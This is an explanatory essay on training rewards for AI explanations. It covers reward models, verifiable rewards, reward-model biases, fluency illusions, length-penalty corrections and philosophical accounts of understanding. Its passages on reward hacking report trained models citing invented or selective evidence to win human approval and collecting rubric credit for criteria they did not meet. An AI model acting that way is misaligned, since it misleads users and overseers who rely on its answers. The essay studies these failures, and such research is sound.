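# Rewarding understanding in AI systems: transfer, prediction, error detection and teaching as alternatives to fluent explanation

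## How a training reward works, and what it can see

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions, and much of this phase uses rewards. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to an output. The process then adjusts the model so that its outputs receive higher rewards.

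Many of the outputs are explanations, which are hard to reward well. A good explanation usually comes from someone who understands the subject, but people and models can produce length, a confident tone, tidy structure and technical vocabulary without understanding it. A reward that rises with those features will produce more of them. Teachers had this problem with students long before it arose in AI training, and one of their solutions is to have students use an idea instead of grading how well their explanation reads. Researchers have begun to turn such classroom tests into training rewards, though it is a separate question whether a test still works once a model trains on it.

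### Sampling, scoring, adjusting

Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), shows how a model behaves after pretraining alone. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and other fragments of web pages. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

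The reward stage is a loop. The model samples several answers to a prompt, and because sampling involves chance, the answers differ. Something scores each one. An algorithm then shifts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) so that the high-scoring answers become more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Then the loop runs again on other prompts, thousands of times. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the basic update is

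$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better $y$ scored than the model's typical attempt. If $A$ is negative, the update makes $y$ less likely.

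One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the average score of all the answers in its group, which respond to the same prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the six wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

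The whole answer gets one score, and this algorithm gives every token in the answer the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces sound and unsound steps equally when they appear in the same high-scoring answer.

### Where the score comes from

For a request such as "explain opportunity cost" there is no answer key. Developers therefore collect preference judgements: people, or other models standing in for them, compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

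$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) \;=\; \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Under this formula, the chance that a labeller prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_i$ and $r_j$, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring answer is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three points, about 95%. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices the labellers made.

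The formula has no term for truth, so if labellers tend to pick a false answer, a well-fitted reward model gives that answer a high score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device", and warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn about format and nothing about subtle truthfulness. Some developers drop the separate reward model and prompt a language model to act as judge. Lambert reproduces one influential prompt that tells the judge to weigh "depth" and "level of detail" but ignore length. These instructions are hard to follow together, and the judge still grades answers by reading them.

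A verifiable reward takes the reader out. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, write it as

$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer}(y) = y^{*}\right]$$

which is 1 if the answer in output $y$ matches the true answer $y^{*}$, and 0 if it does not. Lambert's example is the sum of the primes below 20: any response that ends in 77 scores 1. For computer code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on inputs whose correct outputs the developers already have.

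Such checks can be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a training run on code in which 8.82% of the rewarded programs passed the tests used for the reward but failed a stricter set. An audit of 2,821 such cases confirmed that about 48% were wrong code. The rest included adequate programs that failed because of defects in the stricter tests. Writing better tests can fix this problem.

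Even a perfect check of the final answer leaves the reasoning ungraded. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, define a flawed positive as a response that reaches the right final answer but includes at least one logically invalid step along the way. In three models, they estimated that 20–40% of correct responses were flawed positives. When they trained a mathematics model with an ordinary verifiable reward, its accuracy climbed steadily while the flawed share stayed near 30%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because another language model did the labelling, and Ding and colleagues found that many models used this way mark trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors. Still, when they penalised flawed positives during training, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up solving more competition problems. Rewarding right answers reached through flawed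 reasoning seems to help a model while it is weak but hold it back once it is stronger.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes an experiment that shows the same gap without a judge. It keeps the first 90% of a model's reasoning on a problem, discards the rest, and has the model finish again. Some reasoning that first led to a right answer now leads to a wrong one, and vice versa. So a single scored answer is a noisy measure even of the reasoning that produced it.

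### One output and a standing ability

Understanding is further away still, because it is something like what philosophers call a disposition, a readiness to do the right sort of thing when the occasion arises, and not an output. Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) gives the example of a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does. The spectators applaud his skill, but a camera could not record that skill separately from the tumble. Ryle argues that this is because the skill is "not a happening at all", not even a secret one inside the clown's head. Such a disposition also has no single characteristic way of showing itself. Its exercises are "indefinitely heterogeneous", a phrase of Ryle's quoted in the blog post *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012). Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires, but a reward computed from one output is limited in the same way as the camera,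 since it cannot register understanding separately from that output.

Lee and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a verifiable reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by sampling many answers to each. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 76.2%, but the accuracy of the most common of 16 answers fell from 81.2% to 80.2%. Lee and colleagues infer that the reasoning had become brittle. A drop of one percentage point is weak evidence for that, and the most common answer became more accurate on two harder sets of problems. The results do show that average accuracy and the accuracy of the most common answer are separate quantities, and the reward depended only on single answers. Asking the same question repeatedly is also a much narrower test than Ryle's heterogeneous exercises.

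Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to the benchmarks that rank language models, and separates the phenomenon being measured from the task used to test it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviews, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

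The questions in a test are also a sample of the many that could have been asked, and the sample can mislead. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of the ability to solve problems with awkward numbers. School examiners likewise have to infer a general ability from a few answers, which is why the US National Research Council's *Knowing What Students Know* (2001) treats assessment as reasoning from evidence.

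Training changes a model in whatever way raises its reward, which can make the reward a less reliable measure of what it was meant to assess. Ordinary examinations have a milder form of this problem. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a collection of preference judgements in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against only the first reward model. Both scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second.

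The second reward model in that experiment can reveal only the errors specific to the first. Both models were trained on data from the same collection, so if the raters all overrated polished answers, both models would have learned to do the same and their scores would still have agreed. Developers usually limit the drift with a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model. Many drop the penalty when they train with verifiable rewards, which are less prone to the problem.

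### The disease test

One example is a probability problem in which a disease affects 1% of people. A test detects the disease in 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. If someone tests positive, what is the chance that they have the disease?

The easy way is to count. Of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and the test catches nine of them. The other 990 are healthy, and the test flags about 89 of those. So about 98 people test positive, nine of them are ill, and 9/98 is about 9%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

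$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.09} = \frac{0.0090}{0.0981} \approx 0.092$$

Most people guess far too high, and expertise helps little. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) reports giving this problem to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session, with breast cancer as the disease and mammography as the test. Sixty per cent of them thought the answer was between 80% and 90%.

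Now take two explanations that a model might produce. The first is polished:

> A positive result is highly informative. (1) The assay's sensitivity is 90%, which indicates excellent diagnostic performance. (2) Its specificity exceeds 90%, so false positives are uncommon. (3) Together, these figures show that the probability of disease after a positive result is about 90%.

The second is plain:

> In a group of 1,000 people, ten are ill. The test is positive for nine of them and for about 89 of the healthy people. So of the roughly 98 people who test positive, about 9% are ill.

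The polished explanation confuses the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result, and it never uses the 1%. Its score under a preference reward depends on the raters. Those who share the gynaecologists' first guess will see their view confirmed in professional language and choose it, and the reward model will learn from that choice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models also favour some of these surface features more than people do. Raters who do the count will choose the plain explanation. After Gigerenzer's session, 87% of the gynaecologists could work such problems correctly, so the same people might have trained opposite reward models before and after it.

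A verifiable reward gives the plain explanation a 1 and the polished one a 0. But the bare answer "9%" would also score 1. So would a response that copied the 9% false-alarm rate from the question, because the right answer is very close to that rate. This last response is a flawed positive. Changing the problem so that the disease affects 10% of people would expose the copying, because the copied answer would still be 9% while the right answer would be about 53%. Of 1,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill would test positive, along with 81 of the 900 who are healthy, which gives 90/171.

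That second question is a small test of transfer, in which the learner applies an idea to a problem unlike the ones they learned it on. In a test of prediction, the learner commits to an answer about a case whose outcome they have not seen and cannot look up. In a test of error detection, the learner has to find where a piece of work, such as the polished explanation, goes wrong. In a test by teaching, the learner explains the idea to someone else and is graded on how well that person then does on new problems.

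## What reward models and people credit in a fluent explanation

The polished answer to the disease problem was wrong, but it had numbered steps, technical terms and a confident tone. If a reward model scores it above the plain answer, researchers can't tell from the score alone which of these features raised it. To find out, they have to change one feature while keeping the others the same.

### One feature at a time

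Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too much with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). They had a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite an ordinary answer to add one feature. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". Rewriting can change other things by accident, so GPT-4o then rewrote the new answer to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

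People judged 100 pairs for each feature, three to a pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, where the questions needed expertise, the judges were three of the paper's authors. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the reward model's score for the version with the feature minus its score for the version without, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people chose the version with the feature and 0 if they did not. Then, over $N$ pairs,

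$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is how often the reward model picks the embellished version, and miscalibration is how often its pick differs from the majority's. Suppose that in ten pairs the reward model picks the embellished version six times, a skew of 60%, and the majority picks it three times. If those three pairs are all among the model's six, the model and the majority disagree on three pairs, and miscalibration is 30%. If none of them is, they disagree on nine, and miscalibration is 90%.

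Across the five features, the reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. They picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people picked it 20.9% of the time. If the models' and people's choices on jargon were independent, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs, and the measured disagreement was above 50%. So when jargon was the main difference between two answers, the reward models' choices did not usefully predict people's choices.

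Lists were different because people liked them about as much as the reward models did. The reward models picked the list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. That is a good result by this measure, but the measure only tracks disagreement with people, so a reward model that copied every human weakness would have a miscalibration of zero.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between how much of a feature an answer had and whether it was chosen. It averaged +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The difference may come from the training data. When only one of two answers in that data used jargon, labellers had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because jargon often came with other things they liked. The reward models learned this association, and largely did not turn against jargon when the experiment isolated it, even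 though people did.

### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove their reward models' bias toward long answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. Each school mathematics problem in the test had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the right answer of about 477 words. The oldest reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it often scored the right answer higher once it was padded. Padding the right answer made several of the newer models more likely to score the wrong one higher.

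Reward models also favor confident wording. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right answers, the reward models' accuracy in picking them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. Wrong answers also tended to score higher without the hedge than with it, so a model trained on these scores would learn to sound sure whether or not it was right. Reward models favor agreement with the user too. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer highest. Depending on the reward model, the suggested answer then outscored the right answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time.

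Some of the features that reward models favor are hard to anticipate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by Wang and colleagues of one of these reward models. Of the 17 features tested, the reward model gave higher scores for ten that a stronger language model, acting as judge, marked down. These included triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official, and invented supporting details.

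Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for the source of such habits. They trained the same reward model 25 times on different portions of two collections of human preferences, leaving each comparison out of five runs. On comparisons it had not seen, the reward model predicted people's choices well when they had chosen the longer or more compliant answer and poorly when they had not. It mostly got the exceptions right only when they had been in its training data. The reward model had only about one billion parameters, but a larger one led to the same conclusions. The results are associations and may not be causal. They still point to a problem with rewarding explanations, because a language model in training keeps producing answers that the reward model has never seen.

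### Lecturers and their audiences

Reward models learn from human judgements, and fluency can mislead people as well. In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and her colleagues showed students a short video of an instructor giving the same explanation either fluently without notes or haltingly while reading from them. Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but they did no better on a test. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues later found the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture, closer to what students see in a course, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, and fluency again affected how students rated the instructor.

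The better-known "Dr. Fox" experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had a professional actor, introduced as "Dr. Fox", give an engaging lecture with no real content. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they hypothesized that experienced students could still feel they had learned from it. As Walker points out, over 90% of the audience said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, but nobody asked them whether they understood it. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad recreated the lecture and asked students about learning. The students enjoyed it but knew they had learned nothing, according to Kurtz (2014) in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*.

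The question that raters answer matters a good deal. Raters who compare two AI answers usually say which they prefer, which is closer to judging whether a lecture was stimulating than to judging what it taught.

A follow-up study of 207 students (abstract reprinted in Discover magazine) varied a lecture's delivery and amount of content, then gave the students a 26-item test. When the delivery was dull, students rated lectures with more content higher. When it was expressive, their ratings did not depend on the amount of content, but their test scores were higher than after dull delivery. Expressive delivery can therefore help people learn while making them worse judges of how much content a lecture has, so fluency is not purely a fault.

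People also overestimate their own understanding, particularly of how things work. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

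Reading someone else's explanation may produce the same illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy answers from search engines and AI will make this worse. A labeller choosing between two explanations doesn't have to explain the mechanism themselves, which is what led Rozenblit and Keil's participants to lower their ratings of their own understanding.

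### Writing for a fallible reader

Software that grades school essays predates reward models but is built in a similar way. Developers fit it to marks from human examiners, using features of the text that a program can measure. In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, worked with students to build the BABEL generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. Commercial grading software gave its essays high marks. Software fitted to human marks can therefore give high marks to text that any human examiner would recognize as nonsense within a sentence or two.

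Perelman wrote his program to fool the graders, but a model in training can find such weaknesses without anyone intending it. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and had people with limited time check the results. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and wrote less readable code that still passed the checkers' own tests. Human approval rose, but correctness barely changed. A confident tone probably contributes to this, since Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that people catch fewer factual errors in more assertive text.

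Those models are now old. A more recent experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) uses a language model instead of a human reader to check answers against a list of criteria, or rubric. Lamparth and colleagues report that as training went on, the trained model increasingly received credit for criteria it had not really met. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% later. In some of these cases, the model had met only half of a two-part criterion or had just mentioned a related topic. Judges who did not see the rubric rated the trained model higher than its starting point for completeness, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This comparison comes from a single training run.

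### Penalising the markers

An obvious remedy is to penalize the fluency markers, which Bharadwaj and colleagues did by changing the training data. They took pairs of answers in which neither had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that labellers had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on the altered pairs, which gave the models many examples of embellished answers being rejected.

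This partly worked. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's roughly halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. The changes for length, structure and sycophancy were small enough to be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, so the correction did little or no general damage. However, the test pairs came from the same kind of rewriting as the new training pairs, which made the test easier for the corrected models. Bharadwaj and colleagues also did not train a language model with the corrected reward.

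Lamparth and colleagues did take that further step, with a simpler correction. They trained a three-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Group Relative Policy Optimization, and took a fixed amount off the reward for every token:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 8$, every hundred tokens lowers the reward by eight points. Training was run four times at each of three settings, and the resulting models were tested on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions with free-form answers (TriviaQA), for which the models also had to state their confidence.

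| | Before training | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Trivia accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 points, stated confidence rose by four points, and confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty produced none of these changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the harm and judged the penalty a success.

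Lamparth and colleagues call the effect reward bias substitution. In their account, models often write more when they are unsure because they add hedges. A length penalty removes those hedges, and the reward model already gives higher scores to confident answers. This fits the hedging results of Fein and colleagues, who used the same reward model among others. Their account explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy, which accounts for most of the new overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the reward for confidence caused the change. They used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the four runs at the highest penalty varied widely, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment does show that a correction can work as intended and still make the model worse at something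 the penalty did not target.

### Why a benchmark can miss it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check cannot in general distinguish a real improvement from a substitution. Their proof uses a simple case in which an answer has three properties, which we can call length, confidence and quality. In the fixed collection, the three are unrelated. The original reward is their sum, and the corrected reward leaves out length. The correction then changes the average quality and confidence of the trained model's answers by

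$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LQ}$ is the correlation between length and quality in the answers of the *starting* model, $\rho_{LC}$ is the same for length and confidence, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The original reward pushed length up, and that push dragged along whatever went with length in the model's own writing. Removing the push removes the drag. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, quality improves. If they tend to be better, it drops. And if they hedge more, confidence rises.

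None of these correlations appears in the fixed collection. In the proof, four starting models with different correlations lead to four outcomes: quality improves or falls, in each case with or without a shift in confidence. Any score computed on the fixed collection is identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of every answer there, so more test answers of the same kind would not distinguish them.

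The theorem shows only that these cases exist, not that corrections usually fail. The theorem also depends on the fixed collection differing from what the starting model writes, as it does in standard benchmarks. A companion result shows that measuring both true quality and the other markers in the language model's answers after training is enough to distinguish the outcomes.

Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length bias, by Huang and colleagues, to five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to choose between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

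Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to establish that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. For five, there was evidence of lower quality in at least one setting, which for two of them came from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. One of those two was Fein and colleagues' correction, which did improve results with four of the five reward models. Another twelve works reported better trained models, which is some evidence of improvement, but they did not track enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on quality conclusively. None of the 30 works measured the trained model's confidence.

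### From markers to tests

Even if a developer got every penalty right, the polished explanation of the disease test would still be wrong. It would lose its numbered steps and technical terms, and might shrink to "a positive result probably means about a 90% chance of disease". Removing the reasons for crediting a bad explanation does not supply a reason for crediting a good one. To supply one, the developer has to make the reward depend on something that a person or model with the wrong idea would get wrong.

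The experiments above include such measurements. Carpenter's students rated their own learning and also took a test, and Lamparth and colleagues had their model answer trivia questions as well as collect reward. In both cases the impression did not match the performance, and only the performance measure could reveal the mismatch. Using teachers' tests of understanding would make that performance measure the reward.

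Rewards based on tests of understanding could run into the same trouble. Lamparth and colleagues' framework applies to any single-number reward, including one from a mechanical check, and a test score is still a proxy for understanding. If the test calls for open-ended answers, a judge has to read them and may again give credit for fluency. The expressive lectures in the 207-student experiment did help people learn, so this is not a case for rewarding clumsy explanations. A reward based on what students can do afterwards would give the lectures credit for that learning.

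## What it means to understand something

Whether a test score is a good proxy for understanding depends on what understanding is. As a first definition, to understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on each other and how it connects with other things. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find that philosophers broadly agree on this. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to grasp a connection. Some think it takes certain abilities. Others think it takes an inner model that the person can adjust, or the right kind of process inside the person or machine, regardless of how well either performs.

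### Facts, feelings and recitations

Understanding takes more than knowing a fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), you can know that it is raining just by opening your eyes, without knowing why or when it will stop. Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, point out that it is normal to say Bob knows his phone number but odd to say he understands it. It stops being odd if he can do something more with the number, such as work out how to dial it from abroad.

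Feeling that you understand something is different from understanding it. A bad explanation can relieve someone's puzzlement as well as a good one, which made Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of scientific explanation, wary of tying explanation to understanding at all. The philosopher Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Carpenter's students had the feeling without the understanding when they wrongly thought they had learned more from the fluent instructor.

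People can also recite a correct explanation without understanding it. A student could memorize the plain answer to the disease problem without knowing what would change if the disease were ten times as common. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) quotes a teachers' handbook by Wiggins and McTighe that distinguishes understanding from being able to "know the right answer when prompted".

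### Understanding as a set of abilities

A teacher would naturally take understanding an idea to mean being able to do things with it. David Perkins, an education researcher at Harvard, described understanding as the ability to think and act flexibly with what one knows.

In "Understanding Why", the philosopher Alison Hills lists the abilities involved in understanding why something is so. In the disease problem, a positive result means little because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer from the numbers of healthy and ill people that a positive result will mean little, and they can supply the reason when told that it means little. They can also make both inferences in similar cases. A student who believes the reason only because a teacher gave it may lack most of these abilities.

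De Regt proposes that a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Someone who understands Bayes' rule in this sense sees straight away that a positive test result is less likely to be correct when the disease is rarer.

De Regt is also one of the four authors who turn this view into a plan for a test, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They would measure how well a person or machine understands a phenomenon with three kinds of question:

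- What-questions ask for information. How often does the disease test flag healthy people?
- Why-questions ask for an explanation, often of a contrast. Why does a test that catches 90% of cases give a figure of 9% and not 90%?
- What-if questions change something and ask what follows. Some change a quantity that is already in the problem, for example by raising the share of ill people to 10%. Others bring in something from outside. If the laboratory mixed up all the samples at random, a positive result would carry no information, and the chance of disease would stay at 1%.

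The score is based on the number of correct answers, with some questions weighted more than others, so understanding comes in degrees. Barman and colleagues argue against using only the what-if questions, because such a test would not distinguish a system that can explain a good deal from one that knows nothing. They also suggest using tests of this kind to train models, and warn that training a model to please its users may push it towards vague or wrong answers.

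Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the ability view a mathematical definition. A domain is a set of questions, with a probability $\Delta$ of drawing each one and a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for each answer. A system that gives answer $a(q)$ to question $q$ understands the domain if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Delta}\big[S(q,a(q))\big] \ge PG \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{q\sim\Delta}\big[S(q,a(q))=0\big] \le RID$$

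$PG$ is a passing grade, perhaps 0.7. $RID$ is the highest tolerable rate of "ridiculous" answers, which are those that score zero, and might be perhaps 0.001. The same answer can be ridiculous for one question and not another, as when "I don't know" is given for 1 + 1 rather than for an unsolved problem. With these thresholds, a system that averages 0.95 but gives a ridiculous answer to one question in fifty fails, because its rate of 0.02 is above the limit.

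Checking the second condition takes many questions. Even if a system gives no ridiculous answers, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly drawn questions to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.001. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations as a shortcut, because an explanation of one answer implies answers to many similar questions. The shortcut works only if the system would answer those questions in line with its explanation, and a student who had memorised the explanation would not.

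The philosopher Emily Sullivan doubts that these abilities set understanding apart, because ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, you have to be able to notice when it isn't. If she is right, understanding may be closer to knowledge than the ability view suggests, but an examiner would still look for the same performances.

### Understanding as a model one can adjust

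Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, agrees that understanding is tied to practice but places it in the mind. In his view, understanding something means having a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. Because the manipulation is mental, someone who never acts on the representation can still understand.

The philosopher Stephen Grimm compares such a representation to a moving map whose points are variables. Someone who properly grasps it can anticipate how changing one variable will change the others. For the disease problem, the map might be a mental picture of 1,000 people sorted into ill and healthy, positive and negative. If more of them are ill, the true positives rise and the false alarms fall. A student who has only memorised "about 9%" cannot use that number to work out how the answer would change.

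In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson apply a similar idea to AI. They treat understanding as an internal model of the causal and other relations that make up a phenomenon, and the understanding improves as the model matches those relations more closely. They propose four tests: predicting the phenomenon, achieving goals that involve it, explaining it, and recreating it by producing a model that leaves no part of it unexplained. Prediction can include working backwards from an outcome. For example, an AND gate is a circuit component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so anyone who understands it can infer the inputs from an output of 1.

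Bieger and Thórisson consider prediction alone the least thorough test of understanding, and note that a system can often predict well from correlations without knowing any causes. Failure is also ambiguous, because a system with an accurate model may be bad at reasoning backwards. These problems matter less to Barman and colleagues, who equate understanding with the abilities being tested, than to Bieger and Thórisson, who treat those abilities as fallible signs of understanding.

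### Understanding as the right inner process

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to the ones he receives, based only on their shapes. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the same rules understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

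The best-known reply is that Searle is one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know that a story about hamburgers was about hamburgers. Defenders of the reply say that he would then contain a second system, which does understand. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second system is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

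In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) attacks the narrower view that intelligence (in the sense of having thought or reason) is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His counterexample is a machine that holds a list of every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. A human team wrote the list in advance. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking.

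Block quotes a rough estimate that the list would need $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his opponents are offering a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows it to be unintelligent, and that its inner process is irrelevant.

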